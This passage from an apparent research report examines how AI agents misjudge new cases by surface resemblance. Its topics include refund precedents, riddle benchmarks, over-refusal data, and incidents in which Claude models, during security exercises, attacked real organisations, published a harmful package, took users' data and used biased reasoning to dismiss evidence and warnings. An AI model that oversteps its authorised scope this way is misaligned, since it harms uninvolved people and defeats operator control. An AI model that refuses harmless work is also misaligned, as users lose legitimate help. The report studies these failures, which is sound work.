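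In one example, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six tries. The researchers then added records of three weaker requests, including one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. The model approved the refund in none of six tries when the weaker requests had been denied, and in all six when they had been approved. One of its explanations for approving cited the policy's clause on amenities but not the past cases, so a reader would not have learned what changed the decision.

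Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent without past cases. With them, its approval rates were as follows.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| Not shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Denied | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Changing only the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised the rate by 39.1 percentage points on average. Some of this looks like a fortiori reasoning, though Yao and colleagues do not interpret it that way. The rate is highest in the cell where a weaker request succeeded, which implies that the present one should succeed, and lowest in the cell where a stronger request failed, which implies that it should fail. This reasoning does not settle the other two labelled cells, and their rates are fairly close together. It would be sensible for a court bound by precedent,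 but the model was told to apply the written criteria, and under those criteria the recorded decisions in the two extreme cells were wrong. An agent that reasons this way from a mistaken log entry will reach a mistaken conclusion even though its reasoning is valid.

In a separate run, warning the model reduced the effect of the recorded decisions but did not eliminate it. The effect was 39.0 points with no warning, 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong, and 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on them. When the near-copies belonged to a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 6.3 points and could have been due to chance. Wrong decisions therefore influence the model mainly when their cases closely resemble the new one.

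The recorded decisions also influenced three of the six other models: Claude Haiku 5.5 by 28.2 points, GPT-6 Luna by 23.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 11.0. The experiment detected no such effect in GPT-6.1 Terra or in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the facts of the past cases affected all six. With the decisions hidden, approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. The models may have identified what the request lacked compared with the strong cases, or the strong cases may have led them to apply a stricter standard. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

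If this contrast effect carries over to agents, a prompt full of spectacular disasters could make a moderately risky deletion look acceptable by comparison. Close neighbours that ended badly for ordinary reasons would be safer examples. The requests in this study were selected with DeepSeek to be borderline, so the effects should be smaller where the policy gives a clear answer.

### Matching driving scenes

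A driving agent can compare positions and speeds directly, so it depends less on descriptions in words. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-6 Astra driving agent a memory of dangerous moments on a simulated highway. For each moment, a simulator tries every available action under four versions of the surrounding traffic. An action counts as recoverable if the car can still avoid a collision in all four versions, and as dangerous if it cannot in two or more. The memory keeps only moments that offered both kinds of action, so the choice of action mattered in every stored case.

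To find a match, XMind first keeps only past cases with the same type of scene and the greatest threat in the same direction. It then ranks these cases by a weighted sum of two similarity scores, one for the layout of risk around the car, in a grid of four rows and three lanes, and one for the written descriptions of the scenes.

On a crowded five-lane road, the agent finished 66.7 percent of drives without a collision when it remembered only the last few moments. Adding stored cases raised this to 73.3 percent when they were matched by text, 80.0 percent when matched by layout, and 83.3 percent when matched by both. These results slightly favour safety-relevant features over descriptions. With 90 drives in each condition, layout was six drives ahead of text and three behind the combination. The rate was 78.9 percent when a language model's reflections replaced the simulator's tests, and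 90.0 percent when the stored cases came from the same kind of road.

The agent first chooses an action without consulting the stored cases. It reconsiders only if the best match supports a different action, which keeps weakly related memories from interfering with sound decisions. This works for a driving agent, which must always take some action. It would be inadequate for the maintenance agent, because a false match usually supports what the agent was already going to do. If the agent was inclined to delete something and its nearest case was a safe deletion, it would never reconsider. It should reconsider whenever a past case is its main reason for an irreversible action.

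Guo and colleagues also tested the memory, which came entirely from simulated driving, on recordings of real traffic. In two collections of events, it slightly lowered the risk of the agent's choices. In a third, made up of extreme events where drivers most needed help, the average risk rose slightly because stored cases led the agent to change lanes twice and to stop slowing down once.

### Precedents or written rules

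Past cases show people what a written rule requires, which makes the agent's next decision easier to predict than it would be from the rule alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) sets out the argument for precedents by comparing AI systems with judges. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that rules in ordinary language have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe. The rule "Delete old build directories" is clear for a folder full of compiler output and unclear for one where an engineer has also saved notes. A rule against deleting anything "important" is nearly all fringe, so its effect depends on how the model interprets the word.

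Cases can also settle questions on which people disagree in principle. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people with different values can often agree on the result of a particular case. Engineers and lawyers may never agree on how much lost data matters in general, but they can agree that an agent should not have deleted a colleague's only test results. Researchers at the University of Washington collect such judgements by asking experts which facts would change their answer, such as the age of the people involved, and then using a language model to write versions of the case that differ in those facts. A company could do the same with one deletion, varying who owned the data, whether it was backed up and which server it was on, to produce the harmful cases that its agent's record lacks.

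The evidence on whether precedents improve decisions is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Zhang in which precedents brought decisions closer to the right answers than broad rules did in most of the communities studied. But in Yao and colleagues' own experiment, the strongest models did worse when they saw correctly decided cases. Compared with seeing only the policy, seeing retrieved cases lowered agreement with human judges by 19.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The policies had five or six specific criteria, so precedents had less to add than they would to a vague principle.

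A few unrepresentative cases can skew the comparison, as the contrast effect shows, and a decision-maker who already favours an outcome can look for an analogy that supports it. Sunstein accuses Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of such reasoning in *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that allowed compulsory sterilisation, saying that Holmes started from a broad idea of public welfare and brought in analogies to support it. Sunstein considers this a greater danger with general principles than with precedents, but he concedes that analogy needs some outside theory of which similarities matter. An agent can limit the problem by fixing its rule for retrieving cases in advance and always including the most similar harmful cases.

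Precedents can also conflict. Horty and Bench-Capon note that researchers rarely find a theory that explains every case in a large collection. In Prakken's statement of the reason model, a single contradiction in the case base makes every decision count as forced, including a decision to delete. A contradiction has a more limited effect under the simpler a fortiori rule, because a case must still match the target before it can decide the outcome. If two directories have the same factors but deleting only one did harm, either the table is missing a factor or the safe deletion was lucky. Either way, the agent should stop treating the safe deletion as a precedent until somebody finds out why the outcomes differed.

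An agent may also copy an outcome without understanding the reason for it. Caputo discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that opposite customs can express the same courtesy, so a list of polite acts does not explain what courtesy requires. Similarly, a company may meet its legal duties by deleting customer files promptly on one server and preserving them on another. An agent that had seen only the first server would learn to delete files that it should preserve on the second.

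Caputo recommends using rules and cases together, with decided cases clarifying what general principles mean. The maintenance agent could use cases to judge whether a folder counts as a build directory, while a written rule lists the only servers where it may delete anything. No number of harmless deletions should be grounds for adding a server to that list.

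## When surface resemblance misleads language models

A language model can read the fact that distinguishes a new case from a familiar one and still give the familiar answer. Researchers test for this by changing the detail that determines a well-known puzzle's answer while leaving the wording almost intact. In Gentner's terms, the altered puzzle keeps the original's attributes but loses the relation that made the old solution work. The maintenance agent's equivalent is a directory that looks like the other 300 but belongs to somebody else.

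### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Each pair contains an original problem and an altered version. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must work out when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 solved 86 percent of the original text problems and 30 percent of the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86 to 23 percent, and the average drop across 25 model set-ups was 52 percentage points.

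The models might have mistaken the changed words for typing errors. To check, Yan and colleagues told them that each problem was correct as written and that they should follow it literally. Scores on the altered problems were still 47 points below the original scores, so this mistake explains only a little of the gap. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82 to 44 percent and made models in general too strict, for example by disputing the meaning of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair.

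Worked examples helped somewhat more. Adding the original problem and its solution to the instruction raised nine leading models' scores on the altered problems by an average of 12.5 points. Giving the models five other altered problems with solutions, but no instruction, raised scores by an average of 10.3 points. The best result was 49 percent, from o1, still 37 points below its score on the originals.

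*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 new variants of 25 classic logic puzzles. In one classic, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none can collide, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. A person might also take this clumsy phrase for a mistake, so some of the measured failures may be sensible readings of oddly worded questions.

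The leading models solved nearly all of the unaltered puzzles. On the variants, o3 solved 60 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 54 percent and GPT-4o 30 percent. Five open models scored 5 to 10 points higher when the prompt banned outside knowledge and unstated assumptions and required a final check against the question. The best of these, a Qwen model, reached 56 percent.

Those scores come from 2024 and 2025 models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including some from 2026, on 30 riddles and 30 altered copies that can be answered without a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered copy, he rides out on Monday. Each model answered every item ten times with extended reasoning switched off, and 100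 people answered six items each on paper. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 91 percent came from looking for a trick that was not there, while people more often took real riddles too literally. Prior exposure probably explains part of this difference, because the models had probably read most of the riddles, while the researchers dropped answers from people who already knew a riddle. The study did not test whether prompts or examples would reduce the models' errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points without them, so the error isn't inevitable.

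### Newer models and everyday questions

In February 2026, people online shared a simpler question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be there. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 55 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 in 46 percent, while eight of the twelve models stayed below 30 percent. The researchers selected questions that made a model fail, so these rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

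*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 scenarios that human raters had checked beforehand. When an unstated condition ruled out the tempting option, the models chose correctly 80 to 100 percent of the time. They did worst on questions where something has to be brought along, such as a car to a car wash, averaging 73 percent.

Neither study covers models released after July 2026. The closest evidence on later models comes from the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which wrong decisions on near-identical past cases had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. That suggests the strongest models now copy less, but the experiment did not include requests that kept famous wording while changing a fact.

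### Why a familiar form brings out the familiar answer

The most common explanation is that training repeatedly paired the form with the answer. To test it, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. Across models, each standard deviation increase in recall of a riddle was associated with 43 percent higher odds of solving the original and 24 percent lower odds of solving the altered copy. This is a correlation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was rarely misled despite reproducing as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, so memorization seems to make the old answer more likely but not inevitable.

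Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a second mechanism in 2025, in the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to reply that it doesn't know. Familiar names activate "known entity" *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and these suppress the default. This can happen even when the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model confidently named a famous paper that he did not write. When the researchers switched such features on for an invented person, the model made up a sport for him, which is evidence that the features cause such answers. A familiar directory name might suppress an agent's doubts about ownership in the same way, but that is a guess, because the experiments tested factual questions, not actions.

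Li and colleagues examined how a surface cue and a necessary condition combine. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving at distances d from 10 metres to 100 km. For a trip to a coffee shop, walking makes sense when the shop is near. For a car wash, driving is right at any distance, so a model that treated the car as a requirement would prefer driving throughout. The preference for walking, measured in log-odds, instead followed

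s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative shift. In six of the seven models, the short distance outweighed the shift, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. The seventh answered correctly because it had little preference for walking even when the trip was for coffee. If the maintenance agent decides in this way, learning that another team owns a directory would make it less likely to delete it, but a familiar enough name could still tip the balance.

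The models usually had the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues re-examined cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When the researchers pointed out the trap, or asked about the underlying fact by itself, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

### When it is reasonable to follow the surface

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models' behavior is rational. If nearly every question that looks like a riddle contains a trick, expecting a trick will usually be correct. People also rely on such shortcuts, and an agent that investigated every directory from scratch would get little done.

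The objection justifies a starting expectation, but not ignoring evidence against it. The word "Monday" is in the altered riddle, and it costs nothing to read. The objection is stronger when the decisive fact is out of sight and the agent would have to spend effort to find it. Suppose a share ε of the cases that look safe are exceptions, acting on an exception does harm H, and a check that would reveal it costs c. Relying on the surface is then cheaper than checking only if

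ε × H < c

A wrong answer to a riddle does almost no harm, so a model can reasonably rely on surface resemblance there. But suppose an agent is deleting directories called "build-old", and one in 1,000 of them holds work that took someone 80 hours. Looking up a directory's owner takes a minute. Skipping that check loses an average of 4.8 minutes of work per directory, nearly five times as long as the check takes, even though the name is accurate 99.9 percent of the time.

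The calculation also assumes that ε stays the same, which is false if someone can choose the surface. An employee who wants an audit log destroyed could move it into a folder called "build-old" and wait for the next clean-up. The name's good record does not protect the agent, because the employee is relying on that record. The surface can also mislead by accident, as when a real target happens to share its name with a fictional one.

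### Refusing requests that only look dangerous

A system administrator who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program. A model that refuses because of the word "kill" is also relying on surface resemblance, but here it fails to recognize that the request is like familiar safe ones. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 kinds of harmless prompt that can trigger it, including figures of speech, historical discussion and satire. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes it to harmless prompts that are framed like attacks, for example as role-play.

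Recent models have largely stopped refusing requests that are obviously harmless. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models score close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests, so the tests barely distinguish them. Anthropic found very low rates of over-refusal in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

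*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an example from specialist work. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Some of those questions may have been sensitive, so some of the refusals may have been justified. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses, though they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. That can be a sensible choice when a missed attack would do great harm, but it makes legitimate security work harder.

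### More caution is not better judgement

Suppose a model gives each request a danger score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for dangerous ones. If the model refuses everything above 1, it makes the wrong choice for 16 percent of each group. If the cutoff is lowered to 0, the model misses only 2 percent of the dangerous requests but refuses half of the harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to separate the groups better. With the average scores 3 apart and the cutoff halfway between them, each error falls to about 7 percent.

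Real systems show the same trade-off. In cybersecurity-related tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two general defences against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Without a defence, the model refused 12 percent of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and the two defences added 8 and 16 percentage points. Refusals of ordinary science, maths and coding questions stayed below 1 percent, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the increase. Because a refusal rate on its own doesn't show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, *RefusalBench* (2026) supplements its 141 biology prompts with 15 requests that a model ought to refuse.

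The car-wash studies show that surface resemblance also misleads models outside refusals. Li and colleagues also asked each question with the hidden condition removed. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. The table shows how often each model missed a condition that applied and how often it acted on one that didn't.

| | Missed a real condition (%) | Acted on an absent one (%) |
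|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20 | 39 |
| Human raters | 4 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the first column, but it succeeded partly because it tends to choose the cautious option anyway. All ten models acted on absent conditions more often than they missed real ones.

Prompts can also make models seem to improve when they haven't. Wu and colleagues report that telling models to check whether a task is feasible made them avoid the traps much more often. But every task in the study was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 percent. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and counted both kinds of error. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly helped, by 4 points. A fourth prompt was an instruction to imagine that the most obvious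 resource was missing. With it, DeepSeek R1 acted on absent conditions 31 points more often, and its success when the conditions were present hardly changed.

A prompt that works in a test may fail in use. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt that got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly in all 100 tries. When the researcher placed that prompt inside each of two longer production prompts, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

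### Warning signs

An agent checking its own plan, or a person reviewing it, can look for these signs that a resemblance is doing too much of the work:

- The justification cites a name, a format or a turn of phrase and gives no cause of safety. "It is called build-old, like the others" is a reason of this kind. "A compiler can recreate these files and no process is using them" is not.
- The agent names the type of case before it has described the case itself. On RoR-Bench's image problems, OpenAI's models were especially likely to name the famous optical illusion that a picture resembled. GPT-4.5 fell from 91 percent on the original pictures to 18 percent on the altered ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually did not name the illusion, fell from 63 to 38 percent.
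- The agent changes a given fact to fit the familiar case. One model in the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues said outright that it was reading "the clockwise direction" as "a direction". A maintenance agent might write that the listed owner is "probably out of date" without checking.
- The agent notices a discrepancy and carries on. GPT-5.5 recognised the trap and still complied in 22 percent of the questions from Wu and colleagues, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did so in 44 percent.
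- A refusal quotes an alarming word but does not explain how anyone could come to harm.

A reviewer can cross out the directory's name in the agent's justification and see whether any argument for deleting the directory remains. Even if one does, the name may still have swayed the agent, because a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it, as DeepSeek's did in the refund experiment.

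## When an agent takes real systems for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Each model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which it had to attack a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

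The source cases were the earlier steps of each exercise, in which the models attacked machines built for the exercise. Those attacks were harmless because the machines' owners had agreed to them. The target situations were the systems that the models later found on the internet. All four models falsely matched these systems to the earlier machines, because they relied on resemblances to the exercise and had no evidence that the outside organisations had agreed to anything.

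### What each model relied on

| Model | Resemblance it relied on | Evidence it discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise was simulated, so the internet beyond it seemed to be simulated too | Real web domains; protection against bots on a sign-up page; outside machines installing its software |
| Internal research model | Some replies came back too fast for a real network, and a well-known public file store was missing | Genuine security certificates |
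| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one, and the model could reach it from the exercise network | The data of real users; the lack of any stated permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found had all started at the same time, as if someone had just set up an exercise | Its own remark that they might be unrelated machines |

Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package that its fictional target would install. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. According to Anthropic's first account, from July, it then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and because the clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model,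 so the true date can look like a future one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise and used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Training may have made the agent too quick to conclude that real systems are part of an exercise. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless, dishonest or destructive act by saying that the website or program was not real. It was right each time that they were not real, so these episodes are precedents it could use to make the same excuse in a new situation.

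The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, reached the internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on whether that internet was real, concluding that it was a sealed copy. It assumed the machines near its old target were assigned to other contestants, and broke into one. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

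Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real rather than part of a simulation, and assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. Four separate runs of the model attacked the same company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it entered a stranger's machine. It described what it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility that someone unrelated owned it in 1 percent. Anthropic found this incident later and has examined it less, so its main experiments cover the other three models.

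### Reading the evidence one piece at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it the tool outputs from the run (the text returned by commands and websites), one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 percent. It treated 72 percent of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

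The same test on the internal model covered only the period when it was investigating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model classified 66 percent of the evidence as real. The model had originally classified 31 percent as real, 38 percent as simulated and most of the rest as ambiguous. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded that the internet was simulated 75 percent of the time, so its original conclusion was not a rare error.

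These gaps probably overstate the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a question that the model in the run was free to ignore. They also lacked its main reason for expecting a simulation, which was that the prompt had said so. A reasonable agent combines that reason with each new piece of evidence:

odds(simulated | evidence) = odds(simulated) × P(evidence | simulated) / P(evidence | real)

Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and the model then sees an output that is twice as likely on the real internet. The odds fall to about 50 to 1, so the model can correctly treat the output as evidence of the real internet and still conclude that it is probably in a simulation. After ten independent outputs of this kind, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 could not reach those odds because it had already concluded that it was in a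 simulation and interpreted most outputs accordingly, sometimes counting them as further support.

The 79 percent figure would also be more useful if we knew how often fresh copies mistake the outputs of a well-made simulation for real ones. If they did so just as often, the outputs would be no evidence of whether a system was real. Designers of security exercises do imitate real systems, and Anthropic pointed out in July that a target's realistic appearance is not clear evidence that it is real.

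Mythos 5's answers during the run are harder to explain this way. Anthropic paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 of 1,881 and was close to zero when it published the package, even though the model had by then collected more evidence that the internet was real.

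The answers also depended on things irrelevant to the truth. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers, and in 27 percent when it was promised that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back what it was doing in 7 percent. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5 percent to 2 percent or less when challenged, though it had learned nothing new.

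### Whether the belief explains the actions

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often with one detail changed. The researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to its plan. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent, the same as before.

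When a line stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So the belief had some influence, but only when the evidence was conclusive. An agent about to attack someone's system should need much less evidence than that to stop. Even a 10 percent chance that the owner is a stranger should be enough, because a mistaken attack does the owner a lot of harm, while stopping only leaves an exercise unsolved.

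The internal model had seemed more careful. In its July account, Anthropic singled it out for stopping once it realised its target was real. When the researchers later replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It never did when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

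A low rate like this might still stop an agent eventually. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the agent would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But an agent that has explained away one warning may explain away the next the same way, and could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

### Permission mattered more than reality

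Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so further proof should not have changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried three additions to the session and measured the percentage of replays in which the model acted against the company.

| Addition | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 21 | 69 |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 50 | 17 | 67 |
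| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while information about permission made a large one. We would expect this from the earlier argument about determinations. Whether attacking a system is acceptable depends much more on whether the owner has agreed than on whether the system is real, since companies do hire people to attack their real systems.

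Without prompting, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays. When asked directly whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. The researchers then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system, and the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. That question strongly suggests the right answer, so some of the agreement may be deference to the person asking.

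Opus 4.7 should have stopped, given its own estimates of what the system was. When Anthropic asked, the model gave an average probability of 47 percent to a real company taking part by arrangement, 27 percent to something built for the exercise and 25 percent to an uninvolved real company. An agent that sees a one in four chance of attacking an uninvolved company should ask first. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a related error in which its agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

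### Reminders and a way out

The operator's note worked on Opus 4.7, but an instruction can become less effective within a few steps. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 session saying that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped in replays. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the message was the last thing it read, 55 percent when one turn of its own work followed the message, 45 percent after two turns and 40 percent after three. The other two models showed the same pattern.

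Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action because it is already following it. But the cause may be simpler if the turns after the message came unchanged from the original run. The model would then have been reading a record in which it had apparently already ignored the message, and language-model agents tend to repeat the behavior in their stored examples. Either way, a scope rule given at the start of a 20-hour session may have little effect by the end.

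Allowing the internal model to give up had a stronger effect. The researchers changed its instructions to say that if its environment had failed, it could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. In replays from the point where it found that its target was gone, it always gave up within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 percent of the time.

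This helps explain why evidence alone was not enough. In another experiment, the researchers showed the internal model only clear proof that the internet was real. It did not attack any of the real systems, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated. An agent that has to finish an impossible task can stop mistaking one real system for a simulated one and then make the same mistake about another. The early version of Opus 4.6 did its damage because the exit was broken, and it tried to leave eight times before its session ran out.

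### A faulty set-up or a faulty judgement

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The models had acted on a false belief that Anthropic considered arguably reasonable. In September the company withdrew much of this account. It blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

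The July account has a lot in its favor. The prompts contained a false statement and set no limits on where to look for the flag. An environment cut off from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The models kept to their assigned task and did not hide what they did. A human tester whose employer had promised a sealed network would also discount a few odd signs. In a later search of about 481 million recorded sessions, Anthropic found no other incident as severe, although an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth incident.

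The false prompt explains why the models started with the wrong belief, but not why Mythos 5 became more confident in that belief as contrary evidence came in, or why it kept acting when it acknowledged that the target might be real. It searched for money to pay for a phone number so that it could publish its package, which the organiser of an exercise is unlikely to have intended. For Mythos 5, the September account is clearly better supported. Opus 4.7 misread the evidence less and mainly failed to ask about permission, so recklessness describes its error better than bias does. The July account is best supported for the early Opus 4.6, which tried to stop but could not.

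A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bears on this disagreement because AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, not through a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a project run by a real software developer, whom it described as a "persona". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

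Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to resume its task. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack or prepared for it in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in three of 25 replays.

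They also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project in 90 percent of its answers. Many human developers keep such a file, so it is about as likely to appear whether the developer is real or simulated, and it should not change the odds. In 34 percent, the model argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the developer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the developer was the solution. In 21 percent, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme, so a match was guaranteed.

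Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They rule out a simple lack of ability because less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons. They also stress that every invalid reason favoured continuing the attack, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer was real, so bad arguments were always more likely to support "simulated". A case in which the mistaken answer would have ended the attack would better test whether the model's errors favour completing its task. Both teams saw similar behaviour in other models, usually less often than in Mythos 5.

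METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, may still provide a more independent check. Anthropic has agreed to give it access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with it. METR appears not to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses a different document and is based on that document alone. AISI's study is therefore the main outside assessment so far, but it concerns a different incident. AISI also ran the test that went wrong and discussed its findings with Anthropic.

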